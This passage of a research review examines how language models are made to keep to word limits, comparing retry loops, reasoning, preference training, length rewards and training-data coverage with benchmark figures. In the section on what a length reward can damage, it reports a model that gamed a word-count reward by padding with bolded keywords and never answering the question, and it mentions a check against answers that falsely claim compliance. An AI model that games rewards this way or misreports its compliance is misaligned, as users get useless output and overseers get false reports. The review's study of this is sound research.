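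They repeated 20 development questions and 47 test questions across many runs. These are the shares of answers that met all the formal requirements:

| After | Development questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 85.9% | 64.3% |
| 2 attempts | 90.9% | 72.8% |
| 3 attempts | 96.1% | 86.2% |
| 4 attempts | 98.1% | 91.1% |
| 5 attempts | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Final | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Word count caused 94.9% of the errors on the test questions, so the first-attempt rate there mostly measures adherence to the cap. Arvan and colleagues attribute the lower rate on these questions to longer notes and unfamiliar question types. Their prompt may also have contributed, because it set a target of 70 to 75 words, which left almost no room for error.

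The test figures imply an average of about 1.9 attempts per answer, so the loop nearly doubled the number of calls for this step. Nearly two thirds of answers passed at the first attempt, but the first correction fixed only about a quarter of the failures. The failures were evidently concentrated in difficult cases, where telling the model about its error often wasn't enough.

*A 75-Word Limit Shouldn't Take Five Tries*, a blog post about the same system, argues that 64.3% is "the real number" because the final 100% is due to the surrounding software. That is right for comparing models, but a hospital choosing a system would care more about the final rate, the delay, and whether patients can understand the answers.

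The loop did not improve readability because the program had no check for it. On the development questions, the answers were about as long as the clinicians' (72.7 words against 73.5) but were 3.2 US school grades harder to read. The team later tried writing a free answer, then rewriting it in a clinician's style, then cutting it to 75 words. This narrowed the gap to 1.8 grades but took 9.5 times as long.

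Exact targets take more rounds than caps. In Xie and Lee's test of a retry method on MT-Bench-LI, GPT-4.1 reached the exact length 67.4% of the time after an average of 8.2 rounds when it could see its earlier attempts, and 32.0% of the time after 11.6 rounds when it couldn't. Xie and Lee write that a draft followed by a countdown beats the retry methods on quality, but the better retry method scored higher in their own ratings, 5.78 to 5.33.

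### What each method needs

| Method | What the user needs | Use on a closed service |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | a model trained to reason | yes, if the service offers it |
| Countdown or numbered words | a prompt and a program to remove the extra text | yes |
| Running count | control over generation, to pause it and insert text | only if the service allows this |
| Retry loop | a program that counts words and sends follow-up requests | yes |

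Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can use all four methods if the model has a reasoning mode. Users of a closed model usually can't pause it after each sentence, though its maker could do so on its own servers. No published evidence shows that any maker does this for word limits.

The reasoning setting is the most common source of uneven comparisons, because each tester has to choose one. In LIFEBench, Zhang and colleagues used medium reasoning effort for models that offered the choice. In WISE, Zhan and colleagues switched reasoning off for GPT-5.5, so its score of 62.7% may understate the performance its users get.

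*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which the user sets one to three format requirements, such as a length range or a keyword at an exact position, and the last reply has to meet them all. The closed models ran with reasoning on, and nearly all the open-weight ones ran with it off. The best closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the time and the open-weight Qwen3.5 27B passed 22.3%, an apparent gap of 26 points.

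When Xu and colleagues turned on reasoning for Qwen3.5 27B, it passed 37.6% of the time, and the gap shrank to 11 points. Reasoning added 15 points, about twice the gain they found from increasing the model's size from 4 to 27 billion weights. It also raised the average output from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. These results cover format requirements in general, so the gain for word limits alone could be larger or smaller. Another open-weight model, Qwen3.6 27B, matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 without using reasoning, though both Claude models used it.

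## Fine-tuning objectives and their effect on length control

Unlike the run-time methods, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. What the model learns about length depends partly on the objective, the quantity that training tries to raise or lower. Suppose a model tends to write 160 words when the prompt asks for exactly 100. Supervised fine-tuning gives it a 100-word answer to copy. Preference training can give it a 100-word answer and a 160-word one, with the longer one marked as worse. Reinforcement learning can score the model's own 160-word answer by its word count. Researchers have tried all three on open-weight models, sometimes on the same model with the same prompts.

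### Imitating answers of the right length

In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives a prompt and an example answer, and training raises the probability of each token in the answer given the text before it. A 100-word answer might have 130 tokens, and only the last is the end-of-text token, so a model can do well on this objective while learning little about where to stop. Training also includes no answers of the wrong length. Each prediction follows the example's text, so the model gets no practice at ending its own text when it starts to run long.

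For LARFT, Zhang and colleagues tested imitation on purpose-built data. They started with about 1.5 million prompts, each with an answer written by DeepSeek-R1, and filtered out tasks that didn't suit a set length. Other language models then rewrote each remaining prompt to ask for exactly as many words as its answer already had. This left 8,732 examples with targets of 10 to 4,000 words.

Zhang and colleagues trained four small models to imitate these answers, and all four got worse on LIFEBench. Qwen2.5-7B's average length error rose from 31% to 60%. On a separate test of short texts, its average error doubled from 24 words to 48. Yet all four models got closer to the requested length on a test of longer pieces. Zhang and colleagues suggest that long answers dominated the training because they contain more tokens, and that the models had no bad examples to compare with the good ones.

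Imitation also gave poor results with caps. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two versions of Meta's Llama 2 70B on answers that kept within the caps in their prompts. Afterwards, the base version, which had only been pretrained, still broke 46.7% of caps in a test. The chat version, which Meta had already post-trained, broke 50.5%, up from 28.2% before. The new examples seem to have undone some of Meta's post-training. LARFT's four models had also been post-trained, so these results show that imitation can spoil a model's existing length control, but not that it can't teach any.

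### Making the answer over the limit lose

Yuan and colleagues got much better results from preference training. Their method, length-instruction fine-tuning, adds length caps to an ordinary set of preference pairs. They took 3,200 English prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by people, each with the two answers that human raters ranked highest. They set aside 223 pairs whose answers differed by fewer than ten words, and made two new pairs from each of the others by putting a length cap before the prompt.

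One cap is loose, ten words above the longer answer, so both answers satisfy it and the raters' choice stands. The other is a random number between the two lengths, so only the shorter answer satisfies it. With answers of 120 and 180 words, the new pairs might look like this:

| Raters preferred | Cap | Winner in the new pair |
|---|---|---|
| the 180-word answer | 190 words | the 180-word answer |
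| the 180-word answer | 150 words | the 120-word answer |
| the 120-word answer | 190 words | the 120-word answer |
| the 120-word answer | 150 words | the 120-word answer |

When raters preferred the longer answer, the model sees the same two answers ranked one way under a cap of 190 and the other way under a cap of 150. Only the number in the prompt explains the difference, so the model has to use it. (The paper puts the number of reversed pairs at 1,083, but by its own rule there should be 1,894, the number of pairs in which the preferred answer was longer.)

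Yuan and colleagues trained on the original and new pairs together using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of each winning answer relative to the losing one, compared with the starting model. DPO does not take into account how far an answer missed the word limit.

For the test, they added caps to 802 everyday instructions. Each cap was the length of the shortest answer that three leading models of the time had given without a limit. These are the shares of answers that broke the cap, with the untrained rates for the two base models taken from the 2024 preprint of *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*:

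| Starting model | Before this training | Ordinary pairs only | With capped pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B base | 62.6% | 65.8% | 7.1% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 28.2% | 15.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3 8B base | 71.6% | 58.1% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.0% | 7.1% | 3.1% |

The last two columns come from the same collection of answers, so the improvement must be due mainly to the caps and the new rankings. The models did not simply learn to write less, since Llama 3 8B Instruct broke fewer caps with the capped pairs even though its average answer was longer (161 words, against 143 without them). When Yuan and colleagues instead penalized length in general, the Llama 2 base model still broke 45.0% of the caps. When they shrank each cap to a tenth of its size, the base model trained on ordinary pairs broke almost all of them, while the one trained on capped pairs broke fewer than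 10%.

The same method also works for minimum lengths. It cut the share of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers that were too short from 18.0% to 3.2%.

Closed models have not always kept to caps better than open-weight ones. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo broke 49.3% of the original caps, GPT-4o 39.0% and Claude 3 Opus 37.0%, while the open-weight Llama 3 8B Instruct broke 7.0%. All of these models are now outdated, and the figures don't show how well current ones keep to caps.

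Yuan and colleagues report no loss of quality on prompts without a length limit, but for the two post-trained models, they cite in their text whichever of two measures looks better. Both measures are win rates from AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judges answers to general requests, and one is adjusted for answer length. Compared with ordinary preference training, Llama 2 70B Chat's unadjusted rate rose from 12.6% to 12.9%, but its adjusted rate fell from 23.3% to 20.5%. Llama 3 8B Instruct's adjusted rate rose from 26.3% to 26.5%, but its unadjusted rate fell from 25.8% to 22.7%. A small loss of quality therefore seems possible.

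### Scoring the word count

In reinforcement learning, the score can depend on the size of the miss. Zhang and colleagues use this reward in LARFT, where L is the number of words in the output and c is the target:

reward = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c)

An output of exactly the requested length gets a reward of 1. The reward falls linearly as the output gets shorter or longer, reaching 0 when the output is empty or at least twice the requested length.

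Training doesn't use this number directly. For each prompt, the model writes four answers, and the program compares each answer's reward with the average for the group. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the four rewards vary. The result is called the advantage. Here is a group of four answers to a request for 100 words:

| Output | Reward | Advantage |
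|---|---|---|
| 80 words | 0.80 | +0.31 |
| 95 words | 0.95 | +1.04 |
| 120 words | 0.80 | +0.31 |
| 160 words | 0.40 | −1.65 |

The mean reward is 0.7375 and the standard deviation is about 0.204, so the 95-word answer has an advantage of (0.95 − 0.7375) / 0.204, or about 1.04. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely, with limits that keep each step small. Unlike imitation, this method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), corrects the model's own habits, because the model wrote the answers being compared.

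Comparing answers within a group can reinforce bad ones. If the four answers had 160, 170, 180 and 190 words, the 160-word answer would have an advantage of +1.34, even though it is 60% too long. Training would still push towards shorter answers, but it would also reinforce this one. If all four ran past 200 words, they would all earn 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. The advantage also applies to the whole answer, so a well-timed ending gets no more credit than an opening sentence that had nothing to do with length.

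The reward is symmetric around the target length, which suits exact targets, the only kind of limit in LARFT's training data. It would suit a cap badly, since answers of 80 and 120 words would receive the same reward when the limit is 100. Many other projects use a pass/fail reward, which suits caps better than exact targets. Under a cap of 100 words, the four answers in the table would receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, with advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. For an exact target of 100, all four would fail, so the group would provide no training signal.

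A length reward doesn't necessarily teach a model to follow length instructions. The one in *How2Everything* (2026) keeps answers close to the length of a reference answer, whatever length the user asks for. This can prevent wordiness, but it doesn't reward the model for meeting a length stated in the prompt.

### Adding practice in counting

LARFT combines the length reward with a second task, counting words. After the model has written its answers, it is given each one back and must state how many words it contains. A program has already counted the words, so the correct number is always available, and supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to give it. Every answer can be used for this task, even one that missed its length target badly.

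The counting task's weight in the overall objective starts at 0.01 and falls to zero by the end of training. Zhang and colleagues intended the model to learn about length early and concentrate on hitting targets later.

These are the length scores on LIFEBench for the four models:

| Model | Untrained | Imitation | Length reward | Imitation, then reward | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 26.9 | 54.1 | 52.2 | 66.4 |
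| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 30.1 | 70.9 | 65.2 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 29.0 | 64.0 | 66.5 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 42.6 | 67.4 | 65.1 | 77.5 |

"Untrained" here means the ordinary post-trained model before this extra training. The length reward helped every model, and the counting task added another 6 to 12 points. Starting with imitation helped one model slightly and made the other three worse.

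On short texts, the reward accounted for most of the improvement. Qwen2.5-7B's average error fell from 24 words to 9 with the reward alone and to 7 with LARFT. Llama-3.1-8B's average error was slightly lower with the reward alone (6.6 words) than with LARFT (7.0 words).

These scores can't be compared with LIFEBench's original ranking because Zhang and colleagues excluded targets above 4,000 words, which some of the models can't produce. They estimate that this removed about 10% of the test, although two of LIFEBench's ten target lengths, or 20%, are above 4,000 words.

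They also appear to have calculated the score differently. In 26 of the 28 rows of their results, the score equals 100·e^(−2d) to within rounding, where d is the average deviation. LIFEBench scores each answer separately before averaging, and penalizes answers that are too short more heavily. In the original ranking, Qwen2.5-7B had an average deviation of 36% and scored 37.3, whereas the simpler formula would have given it about 49.

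The average miss is therefore the safer figure. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 31% to 17% with the reward alone and to 11% with LARFT. The 11% is not directly comparable with the 13% that put OpenAI's o3-mini at the top of LIFEBench, because o3-mini's figure includes the 8,192-word requests, which it handled very poorly.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what the counting task contributes. Training on counting alone had barely changed the models' scores. When they trained on counting first and then with the length reward, the models scored an average of 3.9 points higher than with the reward alone, but 3.0 points lower than with LARFT, which trains on both at once. These two differences are only approximate, because together they put LARFT about 7 points above the reward alone, while the main results give an average of 9.5.

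Keeping the counting task's weight constant, instead of fading it out, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 80.6 to 73.4. Changing the starting weight lowered the score less, to 75.7 with half the usual weight and 79.3 with five times the usual weight.

Some of the gain may come from more varied outputs rather than a better ability to judge length. With the reward alone, the model's outputs quickly became less varied and its progress levelled off, whereas with LARFT they stayed more varied and the model kept improving. Varied outputs help this kind of training because they give it more to compare. Another supervised task might have had a similar effect, and replacing the counting task with an unrelated one would show how much the counting matters.

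### Preference training and reinforcement learning on the same prompts

LARFT's results don't include preference training, but Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) compared it with reinforcement learning in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, using the same prompts and checking programs for both. Their prompts combined up to five requirements, such as a minimum length, a set of keywords and a format. For preference training, they collected answers from five other models and paired an answer that met every requirement with one that didn't. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and a program checked them.

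They started from two stages of Tülu 3 8B, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI. The scores are for IFEval, a widely used test with 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, including length limits:

| Starting point | Before | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| after supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| after supervised fine-tuning and preference training | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |

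Reinforcement learning scored about 9 to 10 points higher from either starting point, and a second round of preference training slightly lowered the score. Yuan and colleagues, however, got large gains from preference training, perhaps because their pairs isolated one requirement. In the pairs with up to five requirements, the losing answer may have met the length limit but failed another requirement, which would teach the model little about length.

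The preference training also used answers written by other models, while reinforcement learning used the model's own. Some of reinforcement learning's advantage may come from that difference rather than from the reward.

Pyatkin and colleagues raised the score on IFEval's length instructions from 68.6 to 89.3 in their strongest version of the Tülu model. They had trained it on the same kinds of instructions that the test contains, so the result shows how much a length reward can help with familiar requests. How well the skill carries over to unfamiliar requests depends on the training data.

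### What a length reward can damage

A program that only counts words will reward a useless answer of the right length. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues' own training, the prompt asked how a flower shop should set its prices to maximize profit, and required at least 972 words, several given keywords and some highlighted text. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never addressed the question.

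The Tülu model's AlpacaEval score also fell, from 33.5 to 21.3, while its results in mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points. To limit these declines, Pyatkin and colleagues added a model trained on human preferences. An answer that met at least some of the requirements gained a point if this model rated it highly and lost half a point if it didn't. This raised the AlpacaEval score to 31.6 but lowered the IFEval score from 92.2 to 86.1.

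Damage to other skills varied a lot between models in LARFT. Llama-3.1-8B paid the most for its better length control:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained | Length reward | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average miss on LIFEBench | 41% | 20% | 13% |
| IFEval | 85.9 | 73.4 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

IFEval scores fell under the plain length reward even though IFEval tests instruction following. The reward checked only length, so the model probably got worse at everything else. LARFT recovered most of the IFEval loss, but not the loss in mathematics.

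Zhang and colleagues' table shows an 8-point drop for LARFT, but their text says the largest drop across three tests of knowledge and reasoning, including GSM8K, was 2.02 points. The average loss they report across all the general tests, 1.45 points, is correct, but the losses were uneven. Qwen2.5-7B lost almost nothing and gained about a point on both IFEval and GSM8K.

A broader reward may avoid the problem. In *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a program checks length, keywords and format, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, checks style and content. Each gives a pass or fail, and the reward is their average. Training the supervised version of Tülu 3 this way raised its scores on IFEval from 68.4 to 84.5, GSM8K from 78.8 to 83.4 and AlpacaEval from 7.9 to 22.0. That model had more room to improve in conversation than the one Pyatkin and colleagues used, which may explain part of the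 difference in results.

Peng and colleagues also tried removing parts of the reward. The IFEval score reached 74.7 with only the program's checks and 81.7 with QwQ-32B checking everything. In a separate test, however, QwQ-32B did worse than programs at picking the better of two answers when the other broke a rule on length, keywords or format. It chose correctly 31.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for programs. Preference training that relies on a model as judge may therefore often fail to penalize an answer for breaking a word limit.

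Scores should be compared only within each study, because the studies report different baselines. Peng and colleagues give Llama 3.1 8B an IFEval score of 72.6 before additional training, more than 13 points below the figure in LARFT for the same model.

### Open weights and disclosed rewards

Open weights don't prevent good length control. Qwen2.5-7B's average length error ranged from 11% to 60% depending on the fine-tuning objective, with no change in its size or architecture. The training is also feasible for a university group. LARFT used eight GPUs, and the runs by Pyatkin and colleagues took about a day each on the same number. Different objectives could therefore produce a wide gap between otherwise similar models. Whether they produced the gap between closed and open-weight models depends on what each developer rewarded.

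Some makers of open-weight models have published how they train models to follow instructions. Peng and colleagues note that the original Tülu 3 already included reinforcement learning on instructions that a program can check. This last stage of training raised its IFEval score only from 81.1 to 82.4, according to Pyatkin and colleagues. They add that many technical reports describe how makers improve instruction following, most often by generating suitable training examples. The four reports they cite cover Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Nemotron-4 and Tülu 3, all open-weight models.

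Moonshot AI trained its open-weight model Kimi K2 partly with rewards from code that checks whether answers meet requirements such as length. It added a separate check for answers that claim to have followed an instruction but haven't. Moonshot also penalized answers that exceeded a token budget, which depended on the type of task and not on a limit set by the user.

Such a reward evidently doesn't guarantee exact counts. Kimi K2.6, a later model in the same family, did poorly on WISE's exact targets, though it easily kept to a wide range. Moonshot may have changed the reward between versions, or the reward may have covered mostly maximums, minimums and ranges.

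Much less is known about closed models. Yuan's group noted in a 2024 preprint that the makers of many popular models have neither released their post-training data nor described it in detail, which makes it hard to tell whether the data included length instructions. The group cites the papers on the closed GPT-4 and the open-weight Llama 2, so the problem affects open-weight models too.

OpenAI and Anthropic may well use length rewards, which could explain their models' lead on WISE's exact targets. But at least one developer of the lower-scoring models has used them too, so the lead would have to come from differences in how the reward works, how much of the training it covers or which lengths it includes.

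## Which lengths and instructions the training data cover

The same training objective can give different results with different training examples. The coverage hypothesis is that a model does worse on limits unlike those in its training data, and it could apply to units, tasks, languages and phrasings as well as lengths. Some earlier results fit this hypothesis. For example, a small Llama model controlled length far better in words than in tokens, and the models in WISE did best with instructions containing the phrase "exactly N words".

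Training data may include answers of a given length, prompts that ask for that length, or both. The answers give the model practice in writing that much, and the prompts give it practice in matching text to a number.

### The longest answers in the fine-tuning data

*LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested four closed and four open-weight models on requests for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as a history of the Roman Empire. All eight produced at most about 2,000 words. Pretraining data include far longer texts, so the researchers suspected that the limit came from the fine-tuning data.

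To test this, they took 180,000 chat examples from the fine-tuning data of GLM-4, removed every answer over a certain length, and trained the pretrained version of the open-weight GLM-4-9B on the rest:

| Longest answer kept | Share of examples kept | Longest output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

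The longest output closely followed the cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 1,000 to 2,000 words doubled the longest output but added only about 3,400 examples, less than 2% of the total. Because so few examples were added, their length is the most likely reason for the increase. However, the experiment measured how much the models would write, not how closely they matched a target length.

The closed models stopped at about the same length, so their fine-tuning data may also have lacked long answers. Bai and colleagues point out that many datasets consist of answers written by stronger models, so a model trained on them would inherit the stronger models' length limit.

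### How the LongWriter data were made

No model would write 10,000 words in a single response, so Bai and colleagues built AgentWrite, which assembles long answers from short ones. GPT-4o first turned an instruction into a plan, with a main point and a word count of 200 to 1,000 for each paragraph. It then wrote the paragraphs in order, with the plan and everything written so far in each prompt.

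LongWriter-6k is a dataset of answers between 2,000 and 32,000 words long. The answers were generated from 6,000 instructions that called for more than 2,000 words, and the dataset is what remained after some cleaning. Half of the instructions came from GLM-4's data and were mostly in Chinese. The other half came from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, and were mostly in English.

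Bai and colleagues mixed these with the 180,000 ordinary examples and trained GLM-4-9B again. They also tried a cheaper source of long answers called back-translation. For this they took 6,000 texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words from pretraining data and had a model write an instruction to fit each one. These are the length scores on their own test of 120 prompts, by the number of words requested:

| Fine-tuning data | Under 500 | 500 to 2,000 | 2,000 to 4,000 | 4,000 to 20,000 |
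|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 83.8 | 77.8 | 25.7 | 0 |
| With LongWriter-6k | 83.9 | 75.6 | 76.0 | 80.3 |
| With back-translated examples | 80.1 | 77.9 | 18.1 | 0 |

Training on LongWriter-6k made a large difference above 2,000 words and very little below. The back-translated texts covered the same lengths but didn't help at all, so it isn't enough for training data to contain long answers. Bai and colleagues blame this failure on messy web text and instructions unlike those real users write.

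### Gains and losses at other lengths

LIFEBench shows what happened to the LongWriter models at each length. These are scores on exact targets:

| Words requested | Llama-3.1-8B | LongWriter (Llama) | GLM-4-9B | LongWriter (GLM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 47.0 | 21.1 | 52.6 | 35.6 |
| 32 | 47.4 | 24.2 | 48.1 | 35.7 |
| 64 | 51.3 | 35.7 | 42.1 | 33.8 |
| 128 | 55.4 | 42.7 | 35.6 | 37.2 |
| 256 | 62.6 | 44.9 | 47.4 | 39.7 |
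| 512 | 68.3 | 54.2 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| 1,024 | 32.8 | 20.5 | 58.4 | 30.3 |
| 2,048 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 10.9 | 30.6 |
| 4,096 | 3.2 | 31.2 | 3.9 | 45.5 |
| 8,192 | 3.7 | 26.1 | 1.6 | 33.7 |
| Average | 38.1 | 31.9 | 35.2 | 37.4 |

The LongWriter versions do better than the original models at every target of 2,048 words or more, which is about the length of the shortest answers in LongWriter-6k. Below 2,048 words, they do worse in 12 of 14 comparisons, which brings the Llama version's average below the original's.

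When asked for 1,024 words in English, the LongWriter models wrote about 2,300 on average for the Llama version and 1,800 for the GLM version. The new training examples may have made them write longer texts.

That may not fully explain the losses. Bai and colleagues started from the pretrained models, whereas LIFEBench compares the LongWriter versions with chat models that had all of their makers' post-training. The LongWriter versions may do worse on short targets because they missed that training. In Bai and colleagues' own test, the models differed only in whether their training included LongWriter-6k, and scores on short requests hardly fell. But that test is lenient and could miss considerable overshooting: a text twice the requested length scores 67 out of 100, compared with 14 on LIFEBench. The gain on long texts is well supported, but the cause of the losses on short ones is unclear.

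If many models learned from data with few answers over 2,000 words, their scores should drop sharply at about that length. Several do:

| Model | Kind | 1,024 words | 2,048 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | closed | 74.7 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 69.0 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open-weight | 65.2 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | open-weight | 63.8 | 24.9 |
| o3-mini | closed | 77.8 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | open-weight | 66.3 | 52.5 |
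| Doubao 1.5 Pro | closed | 63.5 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | closed | 53.6 | 43.7 |

The first four models lose about 40 to 50 points, and the other four lose 14 or fewer. Each group includes both closed and open-weight models, so if a shortage of long examples causes the larger losses, it isn't specific to either kind.

### Tasks, inputs and languages

LIFEBench's other comparisons support the hypothesis less clearly, partly because the paper's main text and appendix describe them differently. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues report that 19 of the 26 models scored lowest on summaries and 14 scored highest on creative writing. In the appendix, question answering has the highest average score. Both can be true if creative writing led by only small margins in those 14 models.

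Summaries did worst at short targets but did better than other tasks at long ones. A long document is hard to compress into a sentence but supplies plenty of material for a long text, which may explain both results more simply than training data coverage does. Coverage could explain the poor scores at short targets, since few people ask for a 16-word summary of a 10,000-word document, but it would not explain the better scores at long targets, since few people ask for an 8,192-word summary either.

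The length of the input may matter more than the task, because every document to be summarized had at least 10,000 words. When Zhang and colleagues experimented with shortened documents, the score of LongWriter's Llama version fell the most as inputs grew, by 13.6 points. Even the best models scored below 50 with inputs over 5,000 words. However, long inputs helped somewhat with long targets, according to the appendix.

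Zhang and colleagues considered the possibility that training rarely emphasizes length instructions in some languages, which is a version of the coverage hypothesis. They report in the main text that nearly all models did worse in Chinese than in English, but in the appendix they report that neither language was consistently better and that models did slightly better in their "native" language.

The average lengths are mixed too. When asked for 128 words or characters, GPT-4o undershot by 2% in English and overshot by 34% in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, overshot by 5% in English and 33% in Chinese. Doubao 1.5 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, undershot by 14% in English and overshot by 6% in Chinese. If makers' home languages are a rough guide to their training data, coverage explains Doubao's smaller error in Chinese but not DeepSeek's larger one.

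### Unfamiliar instructions

Models may also be better at following the kinds of instruction their training data cover. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had learned the kinds of instruction in IFEval rather than a general skill, so they wrote 58 new kinds for a test, IFBench, and another 29 for training. Many models score above 80% on IFEval, but the closed GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the open-weight Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on IFBench. Some of the gap must exist because IFBench is harder, since it includes tasks such as nesting brackets five levels deep.

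Their experiments with reinforcement learning are better evidence, because they changed the training instructions and kept the test the same:

- **Different numbers.** In one run, the numbers in the training instructions never overlapped with those in the test. For example, the model practised limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then faced limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower on IFEval than a model trained on the test's own range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test's did as well or better.
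- **Missing kinds.** Leaving out length instructions or keyword instructions lowered the IFEval score the most. Leaving out instructions about capital letters or format barely mattered.
- **More kinds.** Adding IFEval's own kinds to the 29 new ones raised the IFEval score but had less effect on IFBench.

The experiment with different numbers supports the hypothesis most directly, since the kinds of instruction stayed the same. But the scores cover all of IFEval, so they don't show how much adherence to word limits fell.

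Few results cover word counts. Only one IFBench instruction limits the length of the whole answer, by setting a range of words, and the benchmark groups it with tasks such as including a set number of pronouns or names. After training on the new kinds of instruction together with IFEval's, the Tülu model's score for that group rose by about 8 points, from 45.3 to 53.1. Its score on IFEval's length instructions, which the training had included, rose by 21 points. The contrast fits the coverage hypothesis, but Pyatkin and colleagues don't report a separate score for the word range.

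The form of the conversation mattered as well. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct either on single requests or on conversations in which the user asks for an earlier answer to be rewritten, much as someone might say "now cut that to 100 words". These are its IFEval scores on each kind of request:

| Training | Single requests | Rewriting requests |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 89.1 | 85.2 |
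| Rewriting requests | 81.5 | 90.2 |
| Both | 86.6 | 89.5 |

How well a skill transfers depends on more than what the training data cover. Pyatkin and colleagues also applied their method to the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, on which Tülu 3 8B is based, and had it reason before answering. The resulting model scored lower than the Tülu model on IFEval (88.2 against 92.2) but much higher on IFBench (54.1 against 44.6).

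### New word ranges

In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions*, Nishida and Ishiguro (2026) tested whether training a model on some word ranges helps it keep to others. They trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model that accepts images, to describe photographs in one sentence of either 10 to 14 or 20 to 24 words. The prompts also specified the vocabulary and grammar. A larger model wrote the 1,752 training examples, and a program kept only those that met the requirements. The three models then went through preference training.

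The new prompts asked for 15 to 20 words in one to three sentences, or 30 to 40 words in two to five. These are the shares of 800 descriptions that fell within the new ranges:

| Model size | Before training | After imitation | After preference training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 67.1% | 81.4% | 81.1% |
| 8B | 56.5% | 66.3% | 73.4% |
| 32B | 6.9% | 20.9% | 16.6% |

Training on two length ranges helped models of every size keep to two others, so what they learned carried over to lengths outside their training examples.

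After imitation training, the 32B model kept to the trained ranges 85.0% of the time and to the new ones only 20.9%. The narrow set of examples can't have created this problem, because 744 of the model's 800 descriptions were already too long for the new ranges before the training.

After imitation training, the model wrote more when asked for more, averaging 25 words for the shorter new range and 42 for the longer one, but both averages were about 7 words above the middle of their ranges. Of its 253 descriptions that ran past 40 words, 233 could have stopped at the end of an earlier sentence, between 30 and 40 words.

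Nishida and Ishiguro don't attribute the gap to the word ranges, because the wording, the permitted number of sentences, the photographs and the software also changed. They write that a causal claim would require varying the ranges, sentence counts and wording separately while keeping the photographs, weights, numerical precision and method of picking tokens the same. They also suggest training a 32B model on the new format to see whether the gap narrows.

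### Published data and the comparison between groups

Little is known about how often prompts in fine-tuning data specify a length. The *LongWriter* experiment provides rare figures on answer lengths in one developer's data: 28% of the GLM-4 examples had answers over 500 words, 2% over 1,000 and 0.1% over 2,000. These figures don't show how many of the prompts set a word limit.

According to Pyatkin and colleagues, the makers of the open-weight Nemotron-4 340B created training prompts by combining synthetic instructions with the kinds of instructions used in IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues have released their own training prompts, which attach as many as six requirements to each public instruction. No one seems to have counted how many examples in the large public datasets include a length request, or how many of the answers meet it.

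Even such a count would not show what a model learned. LARFT's examples covered targets from 10 to 4,000 words, but models trained only to imitate them got worse on LIFEBench.

Researchers can test the coverage hypothesis on an open-weight model by changing its training examples and retraining it, but not whether coverage explains the difference between closed and open-weight models while the closed models' data remain undisclosed. A closed model's good score at some length doesn't show that its data covered that length, since a better training objective could have the same effect. Outsiders could look for indirect signs, such as much better accuracy at 500 words than at 463, but a preference for round numbers could also come from pretraining.

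## Alignment choices that pull against a word limit

A model trained on many 100-word answers may still write 160 words when asked for 100, because its developer also trained it to be thorough. Alignment strategy here means the general behaviour a developer trains for, such as helpfulness, thoroughness or caution, apart from any reward for hitting a word count. Training that lengthens answers makes it harder for a model to stay under a maximum, while training that shortens them makes it harder to reach a minimum or a long target.

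### Judges that prefer longer answers

If the judges in preference training pick the longer answer more often, training makes the model write more, whether or not the developer intended it. The prompts in these comparisons rarely state a length, so the model learns to write longer answers in general. To keep to a user's word limit, it then has to write less than it usually would.

According to Yuan and colleagues' summary, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that longer outputs were a significant factor in the gains credited to reinforcement learning. Remedies such as balancing training pairs by length did not help consistently.

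Among the answer pairs that Yuan and colleagues took from OpenAssistant, 2,977 differed in length by at least ten words, and human raters preferred the longer answer in 64% of those.

They may often have been right, because longer answers cover more. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* compared answers to contested questions with a list of the main arguments on each side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 31% of those arguments in answers of up to 100 words and 57% in answers of 700 to 1,000. For Kimi K3, the figures were 33% and 49%. A tight limit cuts some of that content, so a judge who values completeness wants a different answer from a user who asks for 100 words.

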